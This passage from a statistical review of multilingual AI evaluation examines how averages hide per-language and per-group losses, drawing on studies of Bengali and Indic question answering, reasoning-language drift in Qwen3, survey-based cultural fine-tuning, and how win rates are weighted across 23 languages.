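The mean decline is 7.9 points, with a margin of about 5 points either way if the four results are independent and d is 30%. Two comparisons that share a base model, however, have a correlation of 0.5 if the models' errors are otherwise independent and equally large. If every pair of the four comparisons had that correlation, the margin would be 7.9 points, as large as the decline itself, and the four models would provide about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

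Bengali question answering probably got worse in Llama 2 Chat, and perhaps in two of the other three models. A larger Bengali test would help much more than testing more chat models on the same 113 questions, which would add little. With 921 questions, as many as the Arabic test has, the margin of error for a single model would shrink from about 10 points to 3.5.

### Seventy-one examples in 1.3 million

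Ryan and colleagues attribute the decline to the training data. They ran two language-identification programs on the conversations used to fine-tune Tülu and on UltraChat, the collection used for Zephyr.

| Language | Examples in Tülu's data | Examples in UltraChat |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,146,844 | 1,458,969 |
| Korean | 23,293 | 4 |
| Russian | 9,137 | 13 |
| Indonesian | 3,761 | 3 |
| Bengali | 71 | 0 |

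Tülu's developers meant to train on English, but about 13% of their 1.3 million examples were in other languages, mostly because users had shared multilingual conversations with ChatGPT. Only about one example in 18,600 was in Bengali. The multilingual data could explain the broad pattern, in which Tülu improved in six of the nine TyDiQA languages while Zephyr, trained on almost nothing but English, declined in six. But the models differ in many other ways, and Ryan and colleagues say they could not test any single change on its own.

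Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026), in *English is Not All You Need*, ran a controlled version of that test. They fine-tuned five base models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems or on requests that call for a software command, in 220 runs. Each language in a training set had translations of the same examples, so a new language added no new problems. Adding one other language to English-only training improved results in that language in 87.5% of cases, with a median gain of 8.4 points in mathematics. Languages outside the training set improved in 74.4% of cases, with a median gain of 1.6 points, and English usually improved too.

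These results confirm that the choice of training languages matters. However, training in almost any language, including English alone, improved scores over the base model in every language tested, including Bengali. A lack of Bengali examples therefore explains a smaller gain better than it explains a loss.

On Belebele, a reading comprehension test, Tülu improved in all nine languages, including Bengali, after the same training on 71 Bengali examples. A model that reads Bengali better but answers questions in it worse may have changed how it answers. Ryan and colleagues found such a change in a chat version of Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which did worse than its base model in the guessing game. The chat version had started to explain its guesses, and the test cut every answer off after ten tokens (words or word fragments). With a limit of 100 tokens and the prompt format meant for the chat version,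 it was more accurate than the base model.

### A fall of 19 points in Indic question answering

*Outside the Purview of the Reward* (Raj, Malik and colleagues, November 2026) examines the same problem in a much newer model from Gnani.AI, which covers English and eight Indic languages: Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu. After fine-tuning, the company applied reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and training made the answers that scored above the rest more likely. The rewards covered mathematics, correctly structured data, office tasks with software tools, and multiple-choice questions, and none depended on the language of the answer.

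XQuAD, like TyDiQA, tests whether a model can answer questions using a supplied passage. Its F1 score combines the share of words in the model's answer that appear in the reference answer with the share of words in the reference answer that appear in the model's answer.

| Test | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| XQuAD in English (F1) | 67.15 | 78.86 | +11.71 |
| XQuAD in Indic languages (F1) | 36.51 | 17.19 | −19.32 |
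| IndicQA, also answers from a passage (F1) | 26.36 | 17.72 | −8.64 |
| IndicMMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 47.07 | 68.88 | +21.81 |
| School mathematics in Indic languages | 79.60 | 84.60 | +5.00 |
| Translation from English into Indic languages (chrF++) | 14.55 | 36.33 | +21.78 |

The Indic XQuAD score may itself be an average. Raj and colleagues publish a single number with no breakdown by language. They once call it a "macro F1", which suggests an average over languages, but they describe a later fall on the same test as occurring in "one language". If it is an average over all eight, each language could have lost about 19 points. Hindi could also have lost nothing while the other seven lost 22 points each, or four languages could have lost 30 points each and the others fewer than 9. Uneven losses would not be surprising, because Hindi made up 11.1% of the fine-tuning examples while Tamil,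 Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam made up 4.8% each. A developer who split the results only into "English" and "Indic" would have found the decline but could have missed which language lost the most.

The fall is too large to be due to chance in which questions the test included. Even with only 500 questions, the 95% margin of error for the change could not be much more than 6 points. But the study covers one training run, and a second run might have given a different result.

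Raj and colleagues report that the share of answers in English on the Indic test rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Even a correct English answer usually cannot match a reference in Tamil script, so this switch could account for the whole decline without any loss of ability. Grading more leniently, by looking for the reference inside longer answers, changed F1 by at most 0.24 points, which rules out wordiness as the cause.

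However, the 91.7% figure is hard to reconcile with others in the same paper. If it is right, at most 8.3% of answers were in an Indic language, yet 12.86% matched the reference exactly. Some answers must have counted as English and still matched, which is possible when the answer is a year or another number. A separate table lists 80.0% of this model's answers as written mostly in Indic characters, although according to its caption, nobody measured this share for the model. The 91.7% and 80.0% figures can hardly describe the same answers, so the size of the switch to English is uncertain.

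The loss seems specific to giving short answers from Indic passages. The model's scores rose on Indic multiple-choice questions and on mathematics problems stated in Indic languages, so it could still understand these languages. Its translation into them also improved, so it could still write them.

The rewards may have encouraged English indirectly. When the model answered the same prompt in both Latin and Indic script, the Latin-script answers received 0.168 more reward on average, with a 95% interval from 0.149 to 0.187. Most of that difference came from the structured-data and office tasks, where a correct output can consist of English field names. Script may not have caused the difference, because the answers also varied in length and correctness. The difference shrank to 0.066 when Raj and colleagues included very short answers.

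They also trained a second version from the same starting point, adding Indic tasks and a reward for using the right script. Its F1 on the Indic XQuAD test was 50.44, compared with 17.19 for the first version, but it scored about 13 points lower on a programming test and 14 points lower on a test of general knowledge. Over 33 tests, the first version averaged 66.119% and the second 66.123%, even though their scores on individual tests differed by up to 33 points.

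Further training on the second version lowered its Indic XQuAD score from 50.44 to 17.67 within 20 steps. This time the rewards came from another model that judged whole answers, and answers became much longer. F1 penalises long answers heavily. A correct 20-word sentence that contains both words of a two-word reference scores only 0.18. Raj and colleagues suspect that their judge gave fuller answers higher rewards but did not test this, and they doubt that length explains the entire fall.

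Changes in answer format can also inflate gains. In the first round of reinforcement learning, the model's score on MATH, a set of 5,000 English problems, rose by 36 points. The share of its answers that put the result in the expected box rose from 55.2% to 91.6%, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1% to 92.6%. Much of the apparent progress in mathematics may have come from better formatting.

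### An average carried by Chinese and Russian

*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) measured ability separately from the language of the reasoning. The study gave versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 model 70 competition mathematics problems, translated into each language, with 16 attempts per problem. An attempt succeeded only if the answer was correct, the visible reasoning was in the language of the problem, and the model finished without getting stuck in a loop. The table gives the percentage of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once under these criteria. The last column gives the five-language mean when any correct answer counts, whatever language the reasoning is in.

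| Version | Chinese | Russian | Spanish | French | Arabic | Mean | Mean, any correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 91.4 | 85.7 | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.7 | 90.6 |
| After fine-tuning in six languages | 85.7 | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 84.6 | 85.1 |
| Then rewarded for correct answers only | 70.0 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 83.7 |
| Or rewarded for language as well | 81.4 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 81.7 | 81.7 |

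The released model averaged 35.7% across the five languages but didn't score close to that in any of them. Chinese and Russian account for nearly all of the mean, and the other three languages are at or near zero. The mean also depends on which languages the researchers included. It fell to 17.9% when they added five more (Icelandic, Swedish, Swahili, Tamil and Urdu), because the model scored zero in all of them.

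In Spanish, French and Arabic, the model failed almost entirely because it reasoned in English. It solved 91% to 93% of the problems in those languages, about as many as in English. In Swahili, the model reasoned in the wrong language and was also worse at math. It solved only 54.3% of the problems, even when correct answers counted whatever language it reasoned in.

Fine-tuning on translated solutions fixed the language problem and more than doubled the mean success rate of a single attempt, raising it by 31.6 points. Spanish, French and Arabic gained 54 to 65 points, but Chinese fell by 16.5 points and Russian by 7.9. Both declines remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. Chinese and Russian had no language problem to fix, so the training only harmed performance in them.

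Some of those losses came from the model repeating itself. The share of Chinese attempts that never finished properly rose by 17.4 points, and in one Arabic attempt the model wrote the same sentence 442 times. The model also became less able to solve the problems. Accuracy per attempt on English problems fell by 8.8 points, even though the model already reasoned in English and now finished more often. Li and colleagues found nearly the same fall, 9.2 points, after fine-tuning on English alone, so mixing languages did not cause the drop.

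The next stage shows that an accuracy score can completely miss a change of language. Starting from the fine-tuned model, the researchers applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy per attempt in the five languages hardly changed, from 61.4% to 60.5%, and the loops almost disappeared. But the share of reasoning in the requested language fell from 99.4% to 8.7%. In Russian, the share of problems with a successful attempt fell from 82.9% to 7.1%, although the model still solved 84% of them when reasoning in any language counted.

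Adding a reward for the right language prevented this, but the first version of that reward was flawed because it gave up to 0.3 for language even when the answer was wrong. On most of the occasions that Li and colleagues recorded, wrong answers received at least 44% of all reward. They then gave the language bonus only to correct answers. The resulting model scored between 80.0% and 87.1% in all five languages, so its mean of 81.7% is a fair description of each. The comparison between the two kinds of reward was not perfectly controlled, because the runs also differed in maximum answer length and the number of problems per training step, and each used a single random seed. Those differences are unlikely to explain a 91-point gap in the use of the requested language.

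Whether reasoning in English is a failure depends on the user. Raj and colleagues let their model reason in any language and rewarded only the language of the final answer. In the test by Li and colleagues, the final answers are numbers, which look the same in Spanish and English. The released Qwen3 model worked about as well in Spanish as in Chinese for someone who wanted only the number, but a student who wanted to follow the steps in Spanish could almost never do so.

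## Fine-tuning on American survey answers, and what it did to Chinese groups

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned models to better represent the groups that the models had represented worst, then measured the effect on all the other groups. For one model, representation of the five target groups improved, and the average effect on the other groups was not significant. But that average combined large losses for Chinese groups with gains for Slovak ones.

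### Sixty-three groups and one question about God

The researchers divided World Values Survey respondents in China, Slovakia and the United States into 72 groups by country, sex, age (four bands) and education (three levels). They call these groups personas because the model has to answer as a member of each. They dropped nine groups with fewer than ten respondents, leaving 23 Chinese, 23 Slovak and 17 American groups. They used Slovakia in place of Poland, which the latest survey wave did not cover.

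The whole evaluation uses one question, "How important is God in your life?", with answers from 1 to 10. The researchers chose it because answers to it differ so much among the three countries. The mean answer is 2.8 in China, where 52% of people choose 1, compared with 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States, where 39% choose 10.

The researchers fine-tuned two models, Bielik-11B-v3 from the Polish open-source initiative SpeakLeash and Alibaba's smaller Qwen3-4B. Bielik's technical report, *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), describes it as optimized for Polish. Each prompt gave a country, sex, age band and level of education and asked for a single number. The models answered 100 times per group, at a temperature that let the answers vary, so the researchers could compare two distributions of answers.

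### How far apart are two sets of answers?

Their measure is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. If F(k) is the share of answers at k or below, then

distance = (|F₁(1) − F₂(1)| + |F₁(2) − F₂(2)| + … + |F₁(9) − F₂(9)|) / 9.

Dividing by 9, the largest possible move, puts the result between 0 and 1.

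Suppose half of a group answers 1 and half answers 10, while the model always answers 5. From 1 to 4, the cumulative shares are 50% for the group and 0% for the model. From 5 to 9, they are 50% and 100%. The gap is 0.5 at all nine points, so the distance is 4.5 / 9 = 0.5. The model's answer is close to the group's mean of 5.5, but the distance is large because nobody in the group answered near 5.

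Something similar happened with medium-educated American men aged 30 to 49. In the survey, 37% of them chose 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. The distance between their answers and Bielik's was 0.365, an average move of 3.3 steps.

The distance is always at least the difference between the two means divided by 9, so readers can check the published figures. The researchers also tested Google's Gemma3-12B without fine-tuning it, and report that it answered 7 for nearly every group in every country. That would put the distance for Chinese groups at about 0.47, but they report 0.199. One of these statements must be wrong, although the error does not affect the two fine-tuned models.

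### Choosing the worst groups by the lower end of an interval

Some groups had more than 300 survey respondents and others barely ten, so the distances were much more reliable for the larger groups. Czolgowski and Iyasele estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the survey. For a group of 15 people, a program draws 15 answers at random from the 15 real ones, putting each back before the next draw, and recomputes the distance. After 1,000 rounds, the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval. The intervals were about 0.30 wide for groups of around ten people and less than 0.05 wide for the largest groups.

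The researchers then ranked the groups by the lower end of each interval. For example, if one group has a distance of 0.42 with an interval from 0.27 to 0.57, and another has 0.36 with an interval from 0.34 to 0.38, the second ranks as worse. Its distance is very probably above 0.34, while the first group's could be as low as 0.27. Ranking by the distance itself would often select small groups whose distances were high by chance.

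This rule suits an experiment that needs reliable targets, but it tends to miss small groups that a model represents badly. With intervals of these widths, a group of ten would need a distance about 0.12 higher than a group of 300 to get the same rank. A developer looking for neglected groups should also list those whose intervals have a high upper end, and collect more data on them.

A model's fit to small groups also looks worse than it is, because sampling noise increases short distances, as it does on the values map. If a group's opinions varied as much as Americans' do on this question, a model that matched the whole group perfectly would still have an expected distance of about 0.11 from a sample of ten respondents and 0.02 from a sample of 350. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) measured this noise floor for American groups in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*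 by comparing each group with resampled versions of itself. It ranged from 0.013 for people aged 65 and over to 0.083 for Orthodox Christians.

### All five American targets improved

Bielik's five worst groups were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele took 236 survey questions unrelated to religion and paired each with the most common answer in each of these groups, making 1,180 training examples. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers. Training took less than 14 minutes on one graphics processor.

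| American target group | Distance before | Distance after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 30–49, medium education | 0.365 | 0.289 | −20.8% |
| Men 18–29, medium education | 0.355 | 0.287 | −19.1% |
| Men 50–64, higher education | 0.340 | 0.290 | −14.7% |
| Women 18–29, medium education | 0.327 | 0.277 | −15.3% |
| Men 18–29, higher education | 0.321 | 0.276 | −14.2% |

The average reduction was 16.8%. A paired t-test, which compares the average change with how much the changes vary between groups, gave p = 0.0006. Because the study ran four such tests, the Bonferroni correction multiplies this by four, giving a corrected p of 0.0024.

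Bielik could not have memorised the right answers, because the training data contained no questions about religion. Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme when remeasured, cannot explain much of the change either, since the survey answers were the same both times. The reported effect size (a Cohen's d of −4.4) is less impressive than it looks, because it divides the mean change by the standard deviation of the changes, which is likely to be small for five similar groups in one model.

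### A small average made of large changes

For the other 58 groups, the mean distance rose by 0.019, which means a slightly worse match. The p-value was 0.081 before correction and 0.325 after it. A developer who stopped there could report that the training helped its targets without significant side effects. The split by country gives a different picture:

| Groups outside the training | Number | Mean change in distance | Mean percentage change | Improved | Worsened |
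|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 23 | +0.077 | +50.2% | 3 | 20 |
| Slovak | 23 | −0.032 | −10.4% | 20 | 3 |
| Other American | 12 | +0.008 | +6.3% | 6 | 6 |

The three country means add up to the overall figure:

(23 × 0.077 − 23 × 0.032 + 12 × 0.008) / 58 = (1.771 − 0.736 + 0.096) / 58 = 0.0195.

This matches the reported +0.019, apart from rounding. The Slovak gains cancelled about two fifths of the Chinese losses. The opposite movements also made the t-test less sensitive, because it compares the mean with the variation between groups. Differences between countries account for about a third of that variation.

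Even without the split, the test gave little reason to rule out harm. The 95% interval for the mean change runs from about −0.002 to +0.042, and its upper end is more than two thirds of the 0.058 by which the targets improved. With the five targets included, the mean distance over all 63 groups rose from 0.232 to 0.245, so the training made Bielik slightly worse on average.

The 50.2% is an average of percentages, so it gives more weight to groups that started with a short distance. For Chinese men aged 65 and over with lower education, the distance rose by 251%, from about 0.125 to 0.439. Without this group, the average would be 41%. The mean distance for Chinese groups rose by 45%, from 0.173 to 0.250.

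Bielik's five worst groups were now all Chinese: men aged 65 and over at each level of education, and less educated women aged 50 to 64 and aged 65 and over. The largest distance among the worst five rose from 0.365 to 0.439, and their average rose from 0.342 to 0.375.

A table of country averages would not have shown this. After training, the United States still had the largest mean distance of the three countries, but that distance had fallen from 0.288 to about 0.277. A developer who published only the worst country's score could have reported an improvement.

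### Could the split be chance?

Czolgowski and Iyasele left the split by country out of their formal tests, but their counts are enough for a sign test. This ignores the size of each change and asks how often a fair coin would give such an uneven result. The probability of at least 20 heads or at least 20 tails in 23 tosses is

2 × (1,771 + 253 + 23 + 1) / 2²³ = 0.0005.

Two models and three countries make six such tests, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by six. The tests leave out groups with no change.

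| Groups outside the training | Improved | Worsened | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik, Chinese | 3 | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Bielik, Slovak | 20 | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |
| Bielik, other American | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen, other Chinese | 2 | 16 | 0.0013 | 0.008 |
| Qwen, Slovak | 9 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen, American | 15 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.003 |

Four of the six results remain significant. The calculation is sound if the question is only whether this fine-tuned Bielik gives different answers for Chinese groups than the original does, because the random variation in its answers for one group is independent of the variation for another.

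The claim that training on American answers generally harms Chinese groups is much harder to support. All 23 groups share one model, one training run and one survey question, so their results tend to move together. With a correlation of less than 0.1 between each pair, the 23 groups would provide only as much information as about eight independent groups. If seven of eight got worse, p would be 0.07. Repeating the training with a different random seed and asking about other values would provide better evidence than adding more Chinese groups.

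The researchers also report that side effects grew with cultural distance from the training targets, with a correlation of 0.57 for Bielik. But they measured this distance as the difference between country means on the same question, so it has only three values (0 for the United States, 0.3 for Slovakia and 3.9 for China). The correlation therefore mostly reflects the differences between the three countries.

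The bootstrap intervals leave out some of the uncertainty, because they resample only the survey respondents and treat the model's 100 answers as exact. If a model's answers for one group have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variation in those answers alone gives the change in distance for that group a standard error of up to about 0.024. Small changes in single groups may therefore be noise, but the 0.31 rise for the oldest, least educated Chinese men is far too large to be noise.

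### Did Bielik learn anything about Americans?

Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the gain for the five targets to cultural patterns that Bielik learned from the other questions, and the side effects to the training having shifted its answers towards higher numbers for every group. But that shift could also explain the gain. Bielik had been answering 5 for people who often answer 10, so higher numbers would bring its answers closer to theirs even if it had learned nothing about Americans.

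The results for the other groups also make the first explanation less convincing. If Bielik had learned how Americans answer surveys, the 12 American groups not in the training data should have gained, but only half of them did. The Slovak groups gained more, although the data included no Slovaks.

The researchers trained Qwen on Chinese answers because its five worst groups were all Chinese, but Chinese groups got worse, as they had in Bielik. Counting targets and non-targets together, 20 of the 23 Chinese groups got worse in each model. The American content of Bielik's training data may therefore not have caused the decline in that model. Training Bielik on Slovak answers, or on the same American answers in shuffled order, would help separate the effect of the content from the effect of any fine-tuning on survey questions.

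### Qwen's targets got worse, but not "significantly"

Four of Qwen's five targets got worse, by 13.5% to 24.0%, and the fifth hardly changed. The mean distance rose by 0.082, about 40% more than Bielik's targets improved. The p-value was 0.0235, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but correcting for four tests raised it to 0.094. In a summary table, this harm appears as "not significant", as does Bielik's average side effect.

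Missing a real harm may be a worse mistake than raising a false alarm, and with only five groups, a real harm is easy to miss. The uncorrected 95% interval runs from 0.018 to 0.145, so the data are compatible with a small harm or a very large one, but not easily with no harm. Of the 18 other Chinese groups, 16 also got worse.

Overlapping intervals for single groups can also hide such a change. For Chinese men aged 65 and over with medium education, Qwen's distance rose from 0.637 (0.553 to 0.711) to 0.723 (0.628 to 0.808). The intervals overlap, but both distances are based on the same respondents, so much of the survey error cancels in the difference.

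The researchers suggest that a model with 4 billion parameters may be too small to benefit from this training. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six models, including Qwen3-4B, on survey answers from China and 13 other countries, and Qwen3-4B's average agreement with respondents rose. Small size alone therefore does not prevent improvement, although their test was easier because the model had trained on other respondents' answers to the same questions.

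Attempts to reduce stereotyping in language models also often fail and have side effects. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried four methods on ten models, each time targeting stereotypes about gender, race, religion or professions. Only 20.6% of the 160 attempts significantly improved the score for the targeted category. About 151 of the 480 checks on the other categories (31.5%) showed significant harm, whereas chance alone would produce about 12 at the usual threshold. The score combines stereotyping with basic coherence, so some of this harm may be a loss of language ability.

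### Does it help to train on every group?

An alternative is to include all the groups in the training data. Suh and colleagues did this for 22 American groups, with the same amount of data for each. Training closed between 38% and 54% of the gap between Llama-2-7B's original distance and the noise floor for each group. American groups that weren't in the training data also improved, but some improved less. For Orthodox Christians, the gap closed by 30%.

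The balanced data may not be the only reason. Suh and colleagues trained the model on the full distribution of answers in each group, while Czolgowski and Iyasele used only the most common answer. When Suh and colleagues tried training on the most common answer, the mean distance fell from 0.173 to only 0.163, versus 0.106 with full distributions. The groups in Suh and colleagues' study also all come from one country, so a shift that helps one is less likely to hurt another badly.

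Including a country in the training data does not guarantee that a model will represent it well. Zhang and colleagues included Nigeria among their 14 countries, but agreement for one Nigerian group fell from 51.5 to 37.6 in a Qwen model and also fell in the other model families.

A country's own score can also hide the loss. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model Tülu 3 on survey answers from 12 countries and tested it on six new questions. The share of respondents whose answers it predicted correctly rose from 49.7% to 57.9%. The model seems to have done well in the two African countries, with an accuracy of 60.9% in Nigeria and 66.5% in Ethiopia, compared with 53.1% in the United States.

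But the model's answers had only 11% of the real standard deviation in Nigeria and 16% in Ethiopia, compared with 70% to 87% in the five Western countries. On whether a man may be justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the mean answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. Measuring the distance between distributions would detect this loss of variety. The survey training widened the gap between Western and other countries, but much of that gap already existed.

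Ziaei also used a bootstrap, but resampled combinations of country and question instead of respondents. The 95% interval for the accuracy of 57.9% runs from 52.0% to 63.8%. If all 10,000 answers were independent, the interval would extend only about one point either way. The wider interval accounts for some of the variation between countries and questions, which is the uncertainty that matters most when a study of cultural bias has only one question.

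## Comparing two models in 23 languages, and what developers report

The cases so far compared one model before and after a change, but developers also use averages to choose between models. The model with the higher average may be the worse choice in a particular language. Kreutzer and colleagues examined this problem by comparing Aya Expanse 8B, from the Canadian company Cohere, with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. Both models date from 2024, so the method now matters more than which model did better.

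### An average lead of 0.49

The test, mArenaHard, has 500 prompts in each of 23 languages. They are open-ended requests without an answer key, so the researchers had GPT-4o judge which model's answer was better or declare a tie. Each model answered every prompt five times. The win-rate difference is

difference = share of comparisons Aya won − share Qwen won.

It runs from −1 to 1, and ties count as zero. In Hindi, for example, Aya won 89.2% of the comparisons and Qwen 10.2%, a difference of 0.79.

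Across the 23 languages, the average difference was 0.49 in Aya's favour, which corresponds to Aya winning about three comparisons in four. But the difference ranged from 0.93 in Hebrew to −0.21 in English, where Qwen was better. Leaving out English would raise the average only to 0.52.

### Why Hebrew needs fewer prompts than Chinese

A few Hebrew prompts were enough to show a significant difference, but 300 Chinese prompts were not. The formula for a paired difference used above for Bengali applies here too, with d as the share of prompts that do not end in a tie. A large lead is easier to detect because it is further from zero and because the results vary less from prompt to prompt when one model nearly always wins.

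In Hebrew, a difference of 0.93 without ties means that Aya wins 96.5% of the time. Six prompts would usually be enough to detect this difference, because two equally good models would produce a 6–0 result, in either direction, only about 3% of the time (2 × 0.5⁶). In Chinese, if there were few ties, the measured difference must have been below about 0.11, because a larger one would have been significant with 300 prompts.

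The table gives the approximate number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size (80% power), assuming no ties.

| True difference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.93 (as measured in Hebrew) | 6 |
| 0.49 (the average) | 30 |
| 0.21 (the size of Qwen's lead in English) | 175 |
| 0.10 | 780 |
| 0.05 | 3,100 |

For all but the largest differences, the number of prompts needed is roughly 8 divided by the square of the difference. A test with 500 prompts per language is far larger than necessary for Hebrew and too small to detect a lead of 0.05 reliably. Developers do not know the differences in advance, but they can choose a sample size large enough to detect the smallest difference that would matter to users. A result that is still not significant, as with the 300 Chinese prompts, does not show that the two models are equally good.

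### Japanese and Portuguese change sides

More prompts would not have fixed another problem. Kreutzer and colleagues ran both models at a temperature of 1.0 and later realised that this had hurt Qwen. They repeated the comparison in four languages at lower temperatures:

| Language | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.75 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | +0.49 | +0.55 | +0.79 |
| Persian | +0.18 | +0.43 | +0.81 |
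| Japanese | −0.10 | −0.03 | +0.43 |
| Portuguese | −0.12 | −0.15 | +0.19 |
| Mean of the four | +0.11 | +0.20 | +0.55 |

At the lower temperatures, Qwen was ahead in Japanese and Portuguese, although its Japanese lead at 0.75 was not significant. Aya still had the higher average at every temperature, so the averages did not show that the better model had changed in two of the four languages. The original average of 0.49 is also probably too high. A confidence interval calculated from the 500 prompts accounts for the choice of prompts but not of temperature.

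Translation can also affect the result. Google Translate produced the non-English versions of mArenaHard. Kreutzer and colleagues compared Aya with Google's Gemma 2 9B on 250 prompts that people had written in five languages, then repeated the comparison after software had translated each prompt into another language and back. Aya's average lead rose from 0.18 to between 0.20 and 0.32, depending on the translation system. It rose most when the translator was a larger version of Aya. In Chinese, Gemma was ahead on the original prompts, but Aya was ahead on the prompts translated by two of the four systems.

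The AI judge is another source of error. Kreutzer and colleagues compared four AI judges with human preferences in 18 languages, using a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o had the highest average, 0.28, but was the best judge in only six languages. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) ranked six models as judges in eight languages. For 7 of the 15 pairs of models, the order reversed significantly between languages. A difference between two languages' win rates may therefore partly reflect how well the judge works in each.

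AI judges may also pick winners based on differences that people would not care about. In the four languages above, GPT-4o declared a tie in fewer than 2% of comparisons. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, 27% to 43% of comparisons ended in a tie in 2024, depending on the language. The figures are not directly comparable because the models and prompts were different, but a high win rate does not necessarily mean users would notice much improvement.

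### How much should each language count?

Any average over languages requires a decision about weights. The figure of 0.49 weights the 23 languages equally and leaves out all others. Those 23 are exactly the languages that Aya Expanse supports, which probably helped it. Kreutzer and colleagues recommend taking each model's supported languages into account when averaging.

The weights given to each language can change which model wins, even with only English and Hebrew. English has well over a hundred times as many speakers as Hebrew. The middle row shows a hypothetical company with one Hebrew-speaking user for every nine English-speaking ones.

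| Weighting | English (−0.21) | Hebrew (+0.93) | Weighted average | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 50% | +0.36 | Aya |
| By the company's users | 90% | 10% | −0.10 | Qwen |
| By speakers | 99% | 1% | −0.20 | Qwen |

Qwen wins whenever English has more than about 82% of the weight. Each of these averages is correct, but they answer different questions.

Weighting languages equally suits a claim that a model works well across languages, because a language with few speakers counts as much as one with many. However, the result depends on what counts as a separate language. A test that includes Danish, Norwegian and Swedish but only one variety of Arabic gives Scandinavia three times the weight of the whole Arab world.

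Weighting by number of speakers estimates how well the model would serve a randomly chosen speaker. In the example, Hebrew then barely affects the result. This weighting also loses most of the precision gained by averaging, because a score that is 99% English is about as uncertain as the English score alone.

A company that wants to know how a change will affect its current customers should weight each language by its number of users. But people tend not to use a model that works badly in their language, so this weighting can give the least weight to the languages with the worst problems. That makes it a poor guide for a company that wants to attract new users in those languages.

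Separate averages for groups of languages avoid having to trade one group against another. Kreutzer and colleagues tried this with 21 languages from a leaderboard of European language models, dividing them into those with more than 50 million speakers, those with 10 to 50 million and those with fewer than 10 million. These are the ranks of five models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge:

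| Model | All 21 languages | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Base | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Gemma-7B | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Mixtral was the best model overall, but Mistral-Nemo-Base was better in the small languages. Minitron ranked fourth in the large languages and eighth in the other two groups. Gemma's overall rank is worse than its rank in any group, which can happen because ranks don't show the size of the gaps between models. A model slightly behind Gemma in two groups and far ahead in the third can beat it overall.

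The researchers call the groups high-, medium- and low-resource, terms that normally describe how much text and other data exists in a language. Speaker numbers are a rough substitute for this, since Finnish and Danish have few speakers but far more digital text than many more widely spoken languages outside Europe. The table also has no confidence intervals, so some neighbouring ranks may differ only by chance.

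### The case for a single average

Despite these problems, one advantage of a single average is its precision, even when results in different languages are correlated. With 500 prompts, the margin of error for a language with a difference near 0.49 is about 0.08. For the mean of 23 languages, it would be about 0.04 if the results were as correlated as those on the mathematics test that Miller analysed.

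An average also helps people who must choose one model for every language, because 23 separate results settle that choice only if the same model wins in all of them. It also gives developers less room to report only favourable results. From the same experiment, Cohere could advertise its lead in Hebrew and Alibaba its lead in English. An average prevents this if the developer fixes the languages and weights before seeing the results. A developer who chooses them afterwards can pick those that favour its own model.

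Overall rankings are often a good guide to how models rank in individual languages. In *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from local exams and other regional sources in 91 languages. The ranking in a single language usually correlated strongly with the overall ranking. If a language has only a small test, the overall ranking may therefore be a better guide than that test, at least when the models' scores are far apart.

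The average is less reliable for choosing among the best models. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest macro-average, 79.7%, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 77.5%. It came first in 55 languages. Another model did better in the other 36, but the difference was significant in only 8 of them. When two models are almost equally good, chance largely decides which comes first, so Gemini was probably the wrong choice in fewer than 36 languages. It may have been the wrong choice in more than 8, because some tests were too small to detect a real difference. The rankings for Oromo, Tangale, Maithili, Jju and Ewe differed most from the overall ranking.

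Even a score for one language can be an average over different groups, so a single Spanish score cannot show which countries a model knows well. Romanou and colleagues asked questions about Spanish-speaking countries in both Spanish and English and compared the accuracy. Using Spanish helped more than average for questions about Costa Rica, Cuba and Bolivia, and less than average for Panama and Uruguay.

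### What 23 model releases disclosed

Developers could publish an average together with the scores behind it, but many disclose very little. Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026), in *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, examined the documents published with 23 models between 2024 and 2026. They gave a release one point for each of the following:

- disclosing the mix of languages in the training data
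- reporting any multilingual test
- listing the languages tested
- naming a method for detecting contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into the training data
- reporting the results of that check.

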